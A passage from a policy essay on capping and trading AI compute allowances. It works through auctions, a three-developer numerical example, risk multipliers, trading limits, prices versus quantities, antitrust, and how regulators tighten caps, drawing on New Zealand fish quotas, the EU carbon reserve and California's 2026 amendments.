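The regulator can also sell the allowances. In a common kind of auction, each company states how many allowances it would buy at each price. The regulator accepts the highest bids until the allowances run out, and every winning bidder pays the lowest accepted price. Newcomers bid on the same terms as established companies, and nobody has to reconstruct past use. The sale also raises money that could fund AI oversight, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives as one of its main reasons to tax the industry. Christoph would spend the proceeds on auditing and model evaluation in countries that lack them. But a buyer who paid the state for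 an allowance will have a stronger complaint when the state later cuts it, particularly if the buyer is a foreign investor.

Auctions are central to Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Its permits are for building chips and robots, not for using them for a year. Growiec and colleagues consider the scheme equivalent to a capital tax that funds a basic income, but harder for companies to evade because they must pay before they build. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the AI Futures Project's planners would extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, or have those chips redesigned, if output seemed likely to reach about twice today's level.

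The LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's numbers for 2032. The United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, which the reviewer thinks is too low. If the robot cap had quadrupled to that level during the year, companies would have bought 60 million new permits for $12 trillion, or about $35,000 per American. That would cover most of the $45,000 dividend each citizen receives in the scenario.

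Before either country could hold an auction, the two governments would have to divide the total. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while the United States would object to a split based on existing stocks. The reviewer sees no obvious compromise and expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

### Three developers and 150 allowances

Three more invented developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, show how the market works. After the cost of chips and electricity, the xth unit of compute is worth $(100 − x) million to Ash, $(80 − x) million to Birch and $(60 − x) million to Cedar, so each further unit is worth $1 million less than the one before. Without a cap, each developer would add compute until another unit was worth nothing, so they would use 100, 80 and 60 units, or 240 in total.

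Now the regulator issues 150 allowances, one per unit. At a price of p, Ash uses every unit worth more than p to it, which is 100 − p units, and the other two do the same. Together they want

(100 − p) + (80 − p) + (60 − p) = 240 − 3p.

This equals 150 when p is 30. Ash then uses 70 units, Birch 50 and Cedar 30.

If each developer started with 50 allowances, Ash would buy 20 from Cedar for $600 million. The 20 extra units are worth $800 million to Ash, so it gains $200 million. Cedar gives up units worth $400 million to it, so it also gains $200 million. Birch does not trade.

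The developers use 70, 50 and 30 units under every method in the table, but their finances differ greatly. The past-use row sets γ at 0.625, which reduces 240 units to 150. Dollar amounts are in millions.

| Method | Starting allowances (Ash, Birch, Cedar) | Ash's net value | Birch's net value | Cedar's net value | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none needed | 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 0 |
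| Equal shares, free | 50, 50, 50 | 3,950 | 2,750 | 1,950 | 0 |
| Past use, free | 62.5, 50, 37.5 | 4,325 | 2,750 | 1,575 | 0 |
| Auction | 0, 0, 0 | 2,450 | 1,250 | 450 | 4,500 |

Cedar does better with equal shares than with no cap, because it can sell allowances that it values less than Ash does. The auction leaves Cedar with a quarter of what it had before the cap, so small developers could well oppose an auction even though it is the fairest to companies that don't exist yet.

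### Risk multipliers

In Christoph's scheme, a developer that uses U units of compute in high-stakes training runs must surrender m × U permits, where m is its risk weight. Independent evaluations would help set m, which might be 0.5 for a developer with strong safeguards and 2 for a careless one. Auditors would check runs at random, and penalties would rise for repeat offenders. If auditors check one run in five, the penalty for a missing permit has to exceed five times the permit's price, or cheating will be profitable on average.

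Lowering one holder's multiplier can raise total compute even if the number of allowances stays the same. Suppose that evaluators halve Ash's multiplier while Birch and Cedar stay at 1. Ash now needs only half an allowance per unit, so it wants more units, but the price of an allowance still falls from 30 to about 18. Ash uses 91 units, Birch 62 and Cedar 42. Total compute rises from 150 to about 196, and Birch and Cedar have expanded without becoming any safer. To bring compute back to 150, the regulator would have to reduce the number of allowances to 109, which means taking 27 per cent from every holder because one of them improved. It could avoid the cut by adjusting the multipliers so that their average, weighted by compute, always equals 1. Birch and Cedar would then need more allowances per unit whenever Ash improved, which would give them a reason to catch up.

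Christoph doesn't say who would turn an evaluation into a multiplier. The evaluators could, but the companies they assess have a strong interest in the result. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press risk assessors to find them safe. They also think a government could more easily use such assessments against one company than it could use a compute limit that applies equally to all. For their own risk-based scheme, they suggest giving several outside assessors the same access to a company as an employee, then taking a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. A regulator could set multipliers that way and publish the reasons.

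Christoph compares the idea to banking, where regulators require a bank to hold more capital against riskier loans. But regulators allowed large banks to estimate some risks with their own models, which often produced conveniently low requirements. The later Basel III rules set a floor that stops a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. A similar floor on the multiplier, say 0.8, would limit the damage from a bad evaluation, but it would also limit the reward for being safe, which the multiplier is meant to provide.

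### Should companies be allowed to trade?

In the example, trading reduces the cap's cost to the three developers by a little under a quarter, from $1.75 billion if each can use only its own 50 allowances to $1.35 billion. The saving depends on how badly the regulator divided the allowances. Under the past-use split it is only $56 million, because Ash already has nearly what it needs. Trading is more useful when companies' needs change quickly, as they do in AI, because no regulator could keep its division up to date.

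Trading also produces a price, from which the regulator can judge how tightly the cap binds. The market for compute itself provides little price information. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes brokers who offer spare capacity over WhatsApp and Telegram. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, noted in August 2026 that buyers and sellers mostly deal in private and do not report prices, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*. The CFTC also asked whether compute is standard enough to trade. Allowances would be standard, because the regulator defines the unit. But a market with three or four companies might see only a few trades a year, and one large order could reveal that a rival is planning a huge training run.

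A company that can sell its spare allowances also has a reason to use less compute, whereas one that can't sell or bank them might as well use them all. This is good for a scheme meant to save electricity but awkward for a safety regulator, because the cheapest way to use less compute is often to find a better algorithm. The higher the price of allowances, the more companies will spend on algorithmic research, and the faster the regulator will have to lower the cap to hold effective compute steady.

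Market power is a more familiar objection. Robert Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market with one large company and smaller ones that take the price as given. The large company distorts the market unless it happens to start with exactly the number of allowances it would use under competition. If it starts with more, it sells too few in order to keep the price high, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price low. If Ash starts with h allowances and can set the price, while Birch and Cedar respond to it as before, the price that suits Ash best is

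p = (170 + h)/8.

If Ash starts with 70 allowances, the price is 30, the competitive level. If it starts with 50, the price is 27.5 and Ash buys only 15 more. If it starts with all 150, the price is 40, and Ash keeps 90, leaving 40 for Birch and 20 for Cedar. So when one company is dominant, the starting allocation does affect how much compute each developer uses.

Ash might also buy allowances just to keep them from Cedar. In the example, each extra unit is worth less to Ash than the last, so buying them all is never worth the price. But if the first company to automate AI research expects to overtake all the others permanently, the last few units could be worth more than the first, and the company with the most money would buy them all.

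The remaining objection is that the harm from compute may depend on who holds the allowances. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so a climate regulator can ignore which companies hold the permits. By contrast, one developer with all the compute may be more dangerous than three with a third each, because it could train a much larger model and gain enormous power over everyone else. The AI Futures Project worries about this and wants dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. But three developers in a close race may take risks that a single one would not, and one company would be easier for auditors to watch.

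If danger grows faster than compute, trading can make things worse. Suppose the danger from each developer is proportional to the square of its compute. With 50 units each, the squares add up to 7,500. After Ash buys from Cedar, they add up to 8,300, which is 11 per cent more, although total compute has not changed. The two companies gained $400 million from the trade, so society loses overall if each of the 800 extra points causes more than $500,000 of harm. Nobody can put a number on this harm, but a regulator can't assume that a trade that benefits both companies also benefits everyone else.

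The price a developer will pay for allowances also depends on the profit it expects and not on the risk it creates, so a cautious developer might sell its allowances to a reckless one that expects to earn more from them. Fist and colleagues say that AI policies should not systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories or lend themselves to misuse that concentrates power in a few companies. Unrestricted trading could do both. Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, leave trading out of their proposal for domestic regulation, and so do Lifland and colleagues.

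### Limits on trading

A holding limit is the most direct remedy. If no developer may hold more than 60 of the 150 allowances, the price falls to 25 and the developers use 60, 55 and 35 units. This keeps about four-fifths of the gain from trading and removes more than half of the extra danger, measured by the squares. California's carbon market limits both how many allowances a company can hold and how many it can buy at one auction. For AI, the hard part would be deciding what counts as one company. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so allowances held in different names might serve the same interests.

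A limit on each training run directly restricts the size of the largest model. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of compute. Despite its title, it restricts each system rather than total compute. Like a cap on the total, this limit would need lowering as algorithms improved, and companies might get around it by splitting their work.

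The regulator could instead require its approval for each transfer, as the US Federal Communications Commission does with radio licences. It could then block a sale to a developer with weak safeguards, and with so few companies in the market the workload would be small. But companies could not count on being able to sell, so they would have less reason to economise on compute and the allowance price would be less informative. The regulator would also have considerable discretion over individual companies, with the dangers that Lifland and colleagues see in risk assessments.

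Trading ratios require less discretion from the regulator. Under a ratio of 1.25 for sales to the largest developer, Ash would get one usable allowance for every 1.25 it bought, and the regulator would cancel the rest. In the example, Ash ends up with about 64 units instead of 70, and total compute drops to between 146 and 147. Several American water-pollution schemes use similar ratios to account for differences in where the pollution goes. Nobody knows the right ratio for compute, so it would be a rough penalty on concentrating compute in one developer.

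A holding limit combined with a limit per run seems the best choice for a first scheme. Companies can read both rules in advance, and both address the danger of concentration without requiring officials to judge each sale.

### When a cap beats a tax

A tax on compute would avoid the problem of cornering, since no company could run out of permits. Martin Weitzman (1974) worked out when a cap is nevertheless better in *Prices vs. Quantities*. If the regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to companies, it could get the same result from either. The choice matters because it does not know. Let c be how fast the value of an extra unit falls as total compute rises, let d be how fast the harm from an extra unit rises, and let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about value. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

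σ²(c − d) / (2c²).

The cap is better when d is greater than c, which means that harm climbs more steeply than value falls.

In the example, c is one-third, and total compute is 150 units under either a cap of 150 or a tax of $30 million a unit. Suppose a discovery then makes every unit worth $15 million more to all three developers. Under the tax, they expand to 195 units. Under the cap, they stay at 150 and the allowance price rises to $45 million. If each unit does $30 million of harm regardless of the total, the cap costs society about $340 million by preventing compute worth more than the harm it would have done. If harm is instead $30 million for the 150th unit and rises by $2 million with each further unit, the best total is about 156 units. Compared with that total, the cap costs society about $50 million and the tax about $1.7 billion.

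Many economists prefer taxes to caps for carbon because one year's emissions hardly change the total in the atmosphere, so each extra tonne does about the same harm as the last. Compute could differ if a certain scale of training would let AI systems improve themselves beyond human control. Harm would then rise very steeply near that scale, which favours a cap. But the case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it could lie anywhere from 100 units to 1,000, each extra unit adds about the same small chance of crossing it, so expected harm rises in a nearly straight line and a tax does better.

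Weitzman's formula assumes that the regulator's errors about value and about harm are unrelated. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a cap does better than the formula suggests when the value of the restricted activity and the harm from it tend to rise together. In AI they probably do, because a discovery that makes compute more useful to companies is likely to make the resulting models more dangerous too. A tax would then let companies use more compute just when the regulator most wanted to limit it. This seems a better argument for a cap than the existence of a threshold, because nobody can locate the threshold.

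A tax has one legal advantage, which is that companies paying it each year hold no asset that a later increase would shrink, although the legislature may be slow to raise the rate. The tax base can also erode, as a cap does. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens rather than FLOP because a more efficient model can produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOP, which would halve a tax on FLOP. A token tax makes sense if the aim is to tax the value of the work that AI displaces, but it would not help to control training, much of which produces no tokens for customers.

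The regulator can also combine the cap with a minimum price at its auctions. It would then sell fewer allowances whenever demand was weak, so the cap would tighten automatically when compute was less valuable than expected. Some carbon markets also have a maximum price, at which the regulator sells extra allowances. This protects companies from sudden costs, but a safety regulator should probably avoid it, because the extra allowances would go on sale when developers wanted compute most.

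### Antitrust

Developers could try to set up a cap without a government. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested in September 2026 that companies in democratic countries might agree to limit, among other things, the compute they use for training. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support or a waiver from antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a "naked" agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn it without considering its benefits. If an agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. An agreement to "collectively slow capability development" looks like a restriction on output,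 and the law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save it if a court put it in the per se category. An agreement to fund safety research jointly, while each company sets its own timetable, would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

A private version of the three-developer scheme would look especially bad. Ash, Birch and Cedar would be agreeing to produce less, dividing the remaining output among themselves and paying Cedar to produce less than its share. Cartels have often used quotas and side payments this way.

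If Congress imposed the same cap, the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with one another. A state legislature could also impose it. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to support their price, because the Sherman Act does not prohibit a state's own acts. But later decisions require the state to express its policy clearly and to supervise any private companies that carry it out. A California cap with quotas set by a committee of developers would be vulnerable to an antitrust challenge if officials approved the quotas without reviewing them.

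On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, includes mandatory risk assessments, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Congress could impose all of these without an agreement between rival companies.

Antitrust law would still cover what companies did in a legal market. If Ash bought allowances to starve Cedar of compute, Cedar could accuse it of monopolisation. Rivals that negotiate sales directly learn about each other's plans, and they might use the talks to fix the price of allowances or of AI services. The regulator could reduce that risk by running the exchange itself, taking sealed bids and publishing only the price and the total number of allowances sold.

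## The ways to tighten a cap and who bears the loss

Ash, Birch and Cedar, the three invented developers, have been trading under a cap of 150 allowances. The regulator now decides that it can safely permit at most 105 units of compute a year, a cut of 30 per cent. It could make the cut in several ways, each of which would divide the cost differently between the developers and taxpayers.

### Eight ways to tighten

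| Instrument | What the regulator does | Effect on allowances that developers already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled decline | Publishes a falling series of caps at the start | None, since holders knew the schedule |
| Unscheduled cut | Lowers the cap below the level it had announced | Share-based holdings shrink; fixed quantities shrink only if the law allows it |
| Freeze | Temporarily bars using, issuing or trading allowances | Holders keep title but have to wait |
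| Higher surrender ratio | Demands more than one allowance per unit of compute | The number stays the same, but each covers less compute |
| Withholding into a reserve | Auctions fewer allowances than planned and stores the rest | None |
| Expiry of banked allowances | Sets a date after which old allowances no longer count | Unused savings become worthless on that date |
| Buy-back | Pays holders to give up allowances | Sellers have fewer allowances and more money |
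| Cancellation | Permanently destroys allowances | None if the regulator destroys its own; otherwise the holder loses them |

A scheduled decline upsets holders least, because the price they pay already reflects it. A developer that buys a ten-year entitlement to a third of the cap, knowing the cap will shrink by 60 per cent a year, will pay very little for the later years. Whoever holds the allowances when the regulator announces an unscheduled cut bears the loss.

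The effect of a freeze depends on whether unused allowances carry over into the next year. Suppose the regulator bars all use for three months, and a developer has just enough chips to use its 50 allowances over a full year. The developer can use 37.5 in the remaining nine months. If the allowances expire in December, the other 12.5 are lost and the freeze has worked as a cut. If they stay valid, the freeze has only postponed the compute.

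Withholding has a similar weakness, because the regulator can later sell the allowances it withheld. Only cancellation removes allowances permanently. A regulator can cancel its own reserve without taking allowances from anyone's account. When Ontario abolished its carbon market in 2018, however, it cancelled allowances that companies had already paid for.

### What the cut costs the developers

With 105 allowances on the market, the price must satisfy

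240 − 3p = 105,

so it rises from $30 million to $45 million. Ash now uses 55 units instead of 70, Birch 35 instead of 50, and Cedar 15 instead of 30.

If the allowances are share-based and each developer is entitled to a third of the cap, each holding shrinks from 50 to 35. The price of an allowance rises by half, so the market value of each holding rises from $1,500 million to $1,575 million, but all three developers are still worse off. Ash buys 20 allowances from Cedar as before, but pays $900 million instead of $600 million and ends up with 15 fewer units of compute. Cedar earns an extra $300 million but gives up 15 units that were worth $562.5 million to it.

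The holdings gain value because the price rises by 50 per cent while the quantity falls by only 30 per cent. In the example, the total value of all allowances peaks at a cap of 120, and a deeper cut to below 90 would bring it under its original level. Holders would therefore receive nothing here under a rule that compensated them for any fall in the market value of their allowances, but nearly $1.7 billion under a rule that compensated them for lost business.

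Even that figure may be too low. The example subtracts the cost of chips from its values, which is right only if a developer can avoid buying chips it doesn't need. A developer that has already bought them saves only the cost of electricity, unless it can sell the chips or use them for work that the cap doesn't cover.

### Fixed quantities and buy-backs

Now suppose each developer's allowance is fixed at 50 units even if the cap changes. The regulator can then reach 105 only by buying back 45 units. Holders can work out that the price will be $45 million per unit after the buyback, so they have no reason to sell for less, and the state pays $2,025 million. That is $337.5 million more than the developers lose in total from the tighter cap, so they gain as a group, although Ash still loses because it needs more allowances than it holds.

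The table shows how much each party gains or loses, in millions of dollars, under four methods of tightening the cap. In the withholding row, the regulator previously gave each developer 35 free allowances and auctioned the other 45, and now holds no auction.

| How the regulator cuts from 150 to 105 | Ash | Birch | Cedar | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-based holdings shrink | −862.5 | −562.5 | −262.5 | 0 |
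| Buys back 45 fixed-quantity allowances | −187.5 | +112.5 | +412.5 | −2,025 |
| Withholds 45 from auction | −412.5 | −112.5 | +187.5 | −1,350 |
| Auctions every allowance, but sells fewer | −937.5 | −637.5 | −337.5 | +225 |

Each row adds up to a loss of $1,687.5 million, the value of the 45 units of compute that nobody uses any more. The table leaves out whatever harm the cut prevents. Withholding looks painless to the holders because their accounts don't change, but the treasury bears most of the loss through lower auction revenue. Cedar gains because the allowances it got free sell at a higher price.

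A surrender ratio has the same effect as shrinking everyone's shares. If the regulator requires developers to surrender 150/105, or about 1.43, allowances per unit of compute, the 150 allowances cover only 105 units. This is the risk weight Christoph proposed, set at the same level for every developer. The price of an allowance settles at $31.5 million, so a holding of 50 is again worth $1,575 million. The ratio could tempt a government that had issued fixed quantities, because each developer would still have the 50 allowances it was promised. Ash's lawyers would call it a 30 per cent cut, and economically they would be right, because each allowance would cover 30 per cent less compute.

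If the regulator also froze trading, each developer could use only its own 35 units. The total loss would grow by $400 million to about $2.1 billion, because Cedar would be using compute that Ash valued much more highly.

### How banked allowances delay a cut

Suppose the three developers had saved 70 allowances between them before the regulator cut the cap to 105. They could use 175 units over the year, which is more than they used before the cut. They probably won't, because an allowance will be worth more once the savings are gone. If they want a 10 per cent annual return for waiting, they will spread their use of the 70 saved allowances so that the price rises by 10 per cent a year until it reaches $45 million.

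| Year after the cut | Price ($ million) | Compute used | Drawn from savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 139 | 34 |
| 2 | 37 | 129 | 24 |
| 3 | 41 | 118 | 13 |
| 4 | 45 | 105 | 0 |

The 30 per cent cut takes effect only in the fourth year. A carbon regulator can accept this delay, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whichever year it enters the atmosphere. But with efficiency doubling every nine months, a compute allowance saved for three years does sixteen times the work it would have done when new. A developer that thought it was close to automating its own research might also use all its saved allowances on one enormous run.

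The simplest remedy is to make allowances expire at the end of the year. To leave some flexibility, a regulator could instead cut each saved allowance to about 40 per cent of its previous value every year, matching the gain in efficiency. Raising the surrender ratio also reduces how much saved allowances cover. At 1.43 allowances per unit, the 70 banked allowances cover only 49 units. Most governments have tightened by issuing fewer new allowances, which has no effect on the old ones.

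### New Zealand's fish

In October 1986 New Zealand introduced individual transferable quotas for most of its fisheries, each a permanent right to catch a fixed weight of a species every year. It abandoned the fixed weights within four years. Mace and Sissenwine, who both worked for the government's fisheries research centre while the scheme was starting, describe what followed in *ITQs in New Zealand* (1992).

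The New Zealand government based each inshore fisherman's quota on the average of his best two catches from three earlier years, so the total was bound to be generous. For some species it was far more than the fish stocks could support. The government spent NZ$42.4 million buying back 15,700 tons of quota, and removed another 9,500 tons by cutting holdings pro rata. Holders knew that pro-rata cuts would follow if the buy-back failed, which probably led them to ask for less money.

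Much of the money may have been wasted. Fishermen held entitlements to 12,200 tons of snapper, which accounted for nearly half of the payments, but had caught only 8,600 tons the year before the scheme began. Mace and Sissenwine suspect that fishermen had inflated their records because they expected quotas. An AI regulator that allocated fixed quantities based on past use could end up paying developers to give up compute they were never going to use.

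Officials chose fixed tonnages partly because they thought these would give the industry certainty. They also believed their catch limits were cautious, so they expected to sell extra quota rather than buy it back. At first the government did sell quota, raising NZ$84.2 million in three years from sales and leases, most of it from 131,000 tons of a deep-water fish called hoki. It had increased the hoki limit partly because of a single survey, whose results later proved to be gross overestimates.

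Then scientists found that orange roughy, a valuable and very slow-growing fish, was much less productive than they had believed. The limit for the largest stock was three times even the most optimistic estimate of what it could sustain. Buying back enough roughy quota would have cost between NZ$60 million and NZ$150 million. Officials had planned to save the income from quota sales and royalties in a revolving fund for such purchases, but the government never created the fund and spent the money on other things. After the initial buy-back, it bought no quota to lower a catch limit. For 1988–89 it reduced the catch in the largest roughy fishery, the Chatham Rise, by swapping quota there for quota on the Challenger Plateau, where the stock was close to collapse within about three years.

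On 1 April 1990, about a year after announcing the change, the government turned every quota into a percentage of the annual catch limit. From then on, lowering the limit reduced every holder's tonnage and cost the state nothing. To win the industry's agreement, the government froze royalties for five years and promised to pay them back to holders as compensation for cuts. But most of the royalties came from the species that needed the largest cuts, so deeper cuts meant a smaller compensation fund. The payments disappointed the industry, which sued for NZ$150 million and settled out of court.

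Within 20 months of the switch, the government had cut the hoki limit from 250,000 to 200,000 tons and the Chatham Rise roughy limit from 32,800 to 23,800. It cut the Challenger Plateau roughy limit by 84 per cent, from 12,000 tons to 1,900. But it left most limits unchanged. It also postponed a plan to cut the Chatham Rise limit by a further 5,000 tons a year because the industry objected, even though new evidence suggested that faster cuts were needed. With quotas held as shares, the government no longer had to pay for a buy-back when it cut a limit, but the holders still resisted. Mace and Sissenwine still think that issuing permanent fixed amounts was a mistake, and their account of the roughy negotiations makes that hard to dispute.

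### The European reserve

The European Union auctions more than half of its carbon allowances, so it could tighten its market by selling fewer. When a large surplus caused the price to collapse, the European Commission proposed "backloading", holding back 900 million allowances from the auctions of 2014 to 2016 and selling them in 2019 and 2020. The European Parliament rejected the idea once before accepting it. Backloading postponed the sales without reducing the total, so it did not change the long-term surplus.

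The EU therefore created the Market Stability Reserve, and put the 900 million allowances into it. Eunews describes the reserve, which the EU established in 2015, as a long-term answer to the surplus. It began operating in 2019, having survived a court challenge by Poland. Each year the Commission calculates how many allowances are in circulation, meaning those that companies hold beyond what they have needed for compliance. A formula then determines how many it withholds from the next twelve months of auctions:

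- If more than 1,096 million are in circulation, it withholds 24 per cent of that number.
- If the number is between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds everything above 833 million.
- If the number is below 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

*190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* (EcoPolitic, 2026) reports that the reserve is taking in about 190.5 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. By the formula, companies were holding about 1.02 billion. The reserve reduces the bank of saved allowances without taking any from companies' accounts, because companies that can buy fewer new allowances have to use their saved ones. In the three-developer example, a regulator that wanted to fully offset the 70 saved allowances in the first year would issue only 35 new ones.

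The EU also lowers the cap itself on a fixed schedule. Each year the cap falls by a percentage of a fixed baseline, which the EU calls the linear reduction factor. The factor was 1.74 per cent until 2020 and 2.2 per cent from 2021. A 2023 reform raised it to 4.3 per cent from 2024 and 4.4 per cent from 2028, and added two one-off cuts totalling 117 million allowances. While the factor stays the same, the cap falls by the same tonnage each year, which is a growing share of what is left. Once the cap is down to half of the baseline, a 4.4 per cent reduction removes 8.8 per cent of the remaining cap.

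Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain level, starting with about 2.5 billion in a single day. No company lost allowances, but the cancelled ones could no longer return to the market. The threshold is now 400 million, the number the reserve held in January 2026. In April 2026 the European Commission's *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026) set out a proposal to stop the cancellations and keep the surplus as a buffer. This would leave more allowances to release in the next decade, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The change needed the approval of the Parliament and of the member states' governments in the Council.

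Ending the cancellations would make the EU's cap looser in the long run than its published schedule and existing cancellation rule imply. That may be sensible for carbon, because a shortage of allowances could make electricity and steel very expensive. It would be a bad rule to copy for compute, because allowances released from a reserve after several years would allow far more capable models than the regulator had in mind when it set them aside.

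### California's 2026 amendments

California's carbon market shows how slowly a regulator can move even when it has clear authority. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), revised its emissions records in 2022 and found that it had set its allowance budgets too high. Staff began publicly discussing changes to the budgets in February 2023. They first planned to start removing allowances in 2025, but delays pushed the start back to 2027. The Board adopted the amendments in May 2026, and they took effect on 1 September.

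The amendments remove about 118 million allowances from the budgets for 2027 to 2030. CARB's staff report lists cuts of 15 million in 2027, 26.5 million in 2028, 35.1 million in 2029 and 41.7 million in 2030. The cap will fall by an average of 11 per cent a year until 2030, and by about 7 per cent a year from 2031 to 2045. Budgets for the whole period from 2027 drop from 3.1 billion allowances to 2.1 billion.

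CARB had considered removing 264 million allowances by 2030, to meet its own climate plan's target of cutting emissions to 48 per cent below their 1990 level by that year. It removed only what the legal minimum of 40 per cent required and left the other 146 million to come out after 2030. IEMAC's *2025 Annual Report of the Independent Emissions Market Advisory Committee* (2026), written by experts who advise the state on the market, criticises CARB for stepping back from its earlier ambition. CARB had already argued that taking all 264 million out of four budgets risked volatile prices, high costs for consumers and companies moving their emissions elsewhere.

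Companies also held about 379 million banked allowances in December 2024, more than three times the number that the amendments remove by 2030. Cullenward (2026), in *CARB's cap-and-invest rulemaking*, asks why CARB did not deal with this bank when it set the new budgets, as he believes a 2017 law required. Danny Cullenward is vice-chair of the advisory committee but was speaking for himself. He notes that allowances cost about $30 in California and about $55 in Washington State, which has no large bank. Washington's caps are also stricter, so the bank explains only part of the difference.

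CARB's limit on how many allowances a company may hold pushes some of those savings back into the market. The limit depends on the size of the annual budget, so when budgets fall, companies with large holdings have to sell. A Jones Day article on Mondaq (2026) estimates these releases at about 22 million allowances a year, compared with 14 million under the old rules, plus a one-time release of about 23 million from tighter rules on linked companies. In 2027, when the budget falls by 15 million allowances, the extra releases could be larger than the cut. CARB intended the releases to offset the cut and keep prices steady. A compute regulator that used holding limits to prevent cornering would also push saved allowances back into the market when it tightened the cap, unless allowances expired each year.

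In April 2026, after industry and legislators had complained about costs, CARB added a reserve of up to 118 million allowances for factories, refineries and oil producers that invest in cutting emissions. *Proposed Amendments to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026), from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, describes these as additional to the cap and warns that they make the state less certain to meet its 2030 target. Cullenward suggests that there may be no net removal. That is possible for this decade's budgets, but only if companies claim the whole reserve, and CARB can issue those allowances for budget years up to 2035. CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026) says that companies must return any they haven't used by a deadline, and that CARB will then retire them. ICAP's *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026)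 adds that CARB must evaluate the programme and report to its board before it issues any. Even if companies claimed the whole reserve, most of the reduction of a billion allowances by 2045 would remain.

The cost of California's cut falls much as in the withholding row of the table. The state has usually given about half of its allowances to utilities and industry for free and auctioned the rest for a public fund. The new rules reduce the total but give industry more free allowances, so the fund gets less. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the fund to receive about $2 billion a year, roughly half of recent amounts. That would leave nothing for several programmes that the legislature had promised to finance, including affordable housing and public transport. Some companies could receive far more free allowances than they need to cover their emissions.

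The auction price rose from $28.81 in May to $32.48 in August 2026, so buyers apparently expect some tightening. But the price is still far below the $68 average that CARB's economic analysis projected under the amendments. California also has a price ceiling, at which CARB sells extra permits without limit. In the three-developer example, a ceiling of $40 million would stop the cut at 120 units instead of 105.

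### How much faster a compute cap would have to fall

Holding effective compute steady would require cutting the cap by 60 per cent a year, which would reduce 10,000 allowances to 625 after three years. At California's rate of 11 per cent a year, about 7,050 would be left, and effective compute would be eleven times its starting level. At the EU's current rate, starting from the baseline, about 8,700 would be left, and effective compute would be fourteen times its starting level.

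The time regulators take to decide is just as much of a problem. Nearly four years passed between CARB's first discussions and the first reduced budget, and algorithmic efficiency would have grown more than thirtyfold in that time. New Zealand changed from tonnages to shares in one year, which Mace and Sissenwine found surprisingly quick, but even in that year efficiency would have grown two and a half times.

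Buy-backs look unworkable at this speed. To cut from 150 allowances to 60 in the example, the state would have to buy 90 at $60 million each. The total of $5.4 billion is more than all 150 were worth before the cut, and Cedar would stop using compute. After three annual cuts of 60 per cent, the state would have bought back 94 per cent of the allowances it had issued.

Under the European reserve, the Commission can withhold allowances without a new law each year because it measures the surplus and applies a formula. A compute regulator could likewise set its yearly adjustment for algorithmic efficiency by formula, with share-based allowances that expire in December. Developers would know the formula, though not the numbers, when they bought their allowances, so most cuts would count as scheduled.

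A formula for tightening a cap works only as long as governments leave it alone. In April 2026, within two weeks of each other, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances and CARB's staff offered industry its reserve of 118 million. Officials in both places were worried about prices and market stability. AI developers could make similar arguments, and a cap that fell by 60 per cent a year would give them reason to do so every year. Of these cases, only the Challenger Plateau cut was as steep as the cuts a compute cap would need, and the government made it when scientists believed the fish were about to run out.

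## Whether the regulator has the legal power to tighten

Suppose the regulator cuts the cap from 150 allowances to 105 and Ash goes to court. The law behind the allowances states that they are not property and that nothing in it limits the government's power to take them away. Denying Ash a property right mainly affects whether the state must compensate it for the cut, and leaves open which official, if any, may make one. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost in court after trying to shrink the allowances in a market it ran under a law with such a clause.

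### The sulphur dioxide case

When Congress created the sulphur dioxide market in 1990, it called each allowance a "limited authorization" to emit. It added that no provision of law should restrict the authority of "the United States" to terminate or limit these authorisations. It also capped power stations' emissions at 8.9 million tons a year. According to EPA, Congress chose not to revisit how it had divided the allowances.

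By 2005 EPA wanted much deeper cuts, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that drift across state lines and damage people's hearts and lungs. It issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule under a different part of the Clean Air Act, which requires each state to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to unhealthy air in another state. The rule covered 28 states and the District of Columbia, and set sulphur dioxide budgets at 50 per cent of the existing allowances from 2010 and 35 per cent from 2015.

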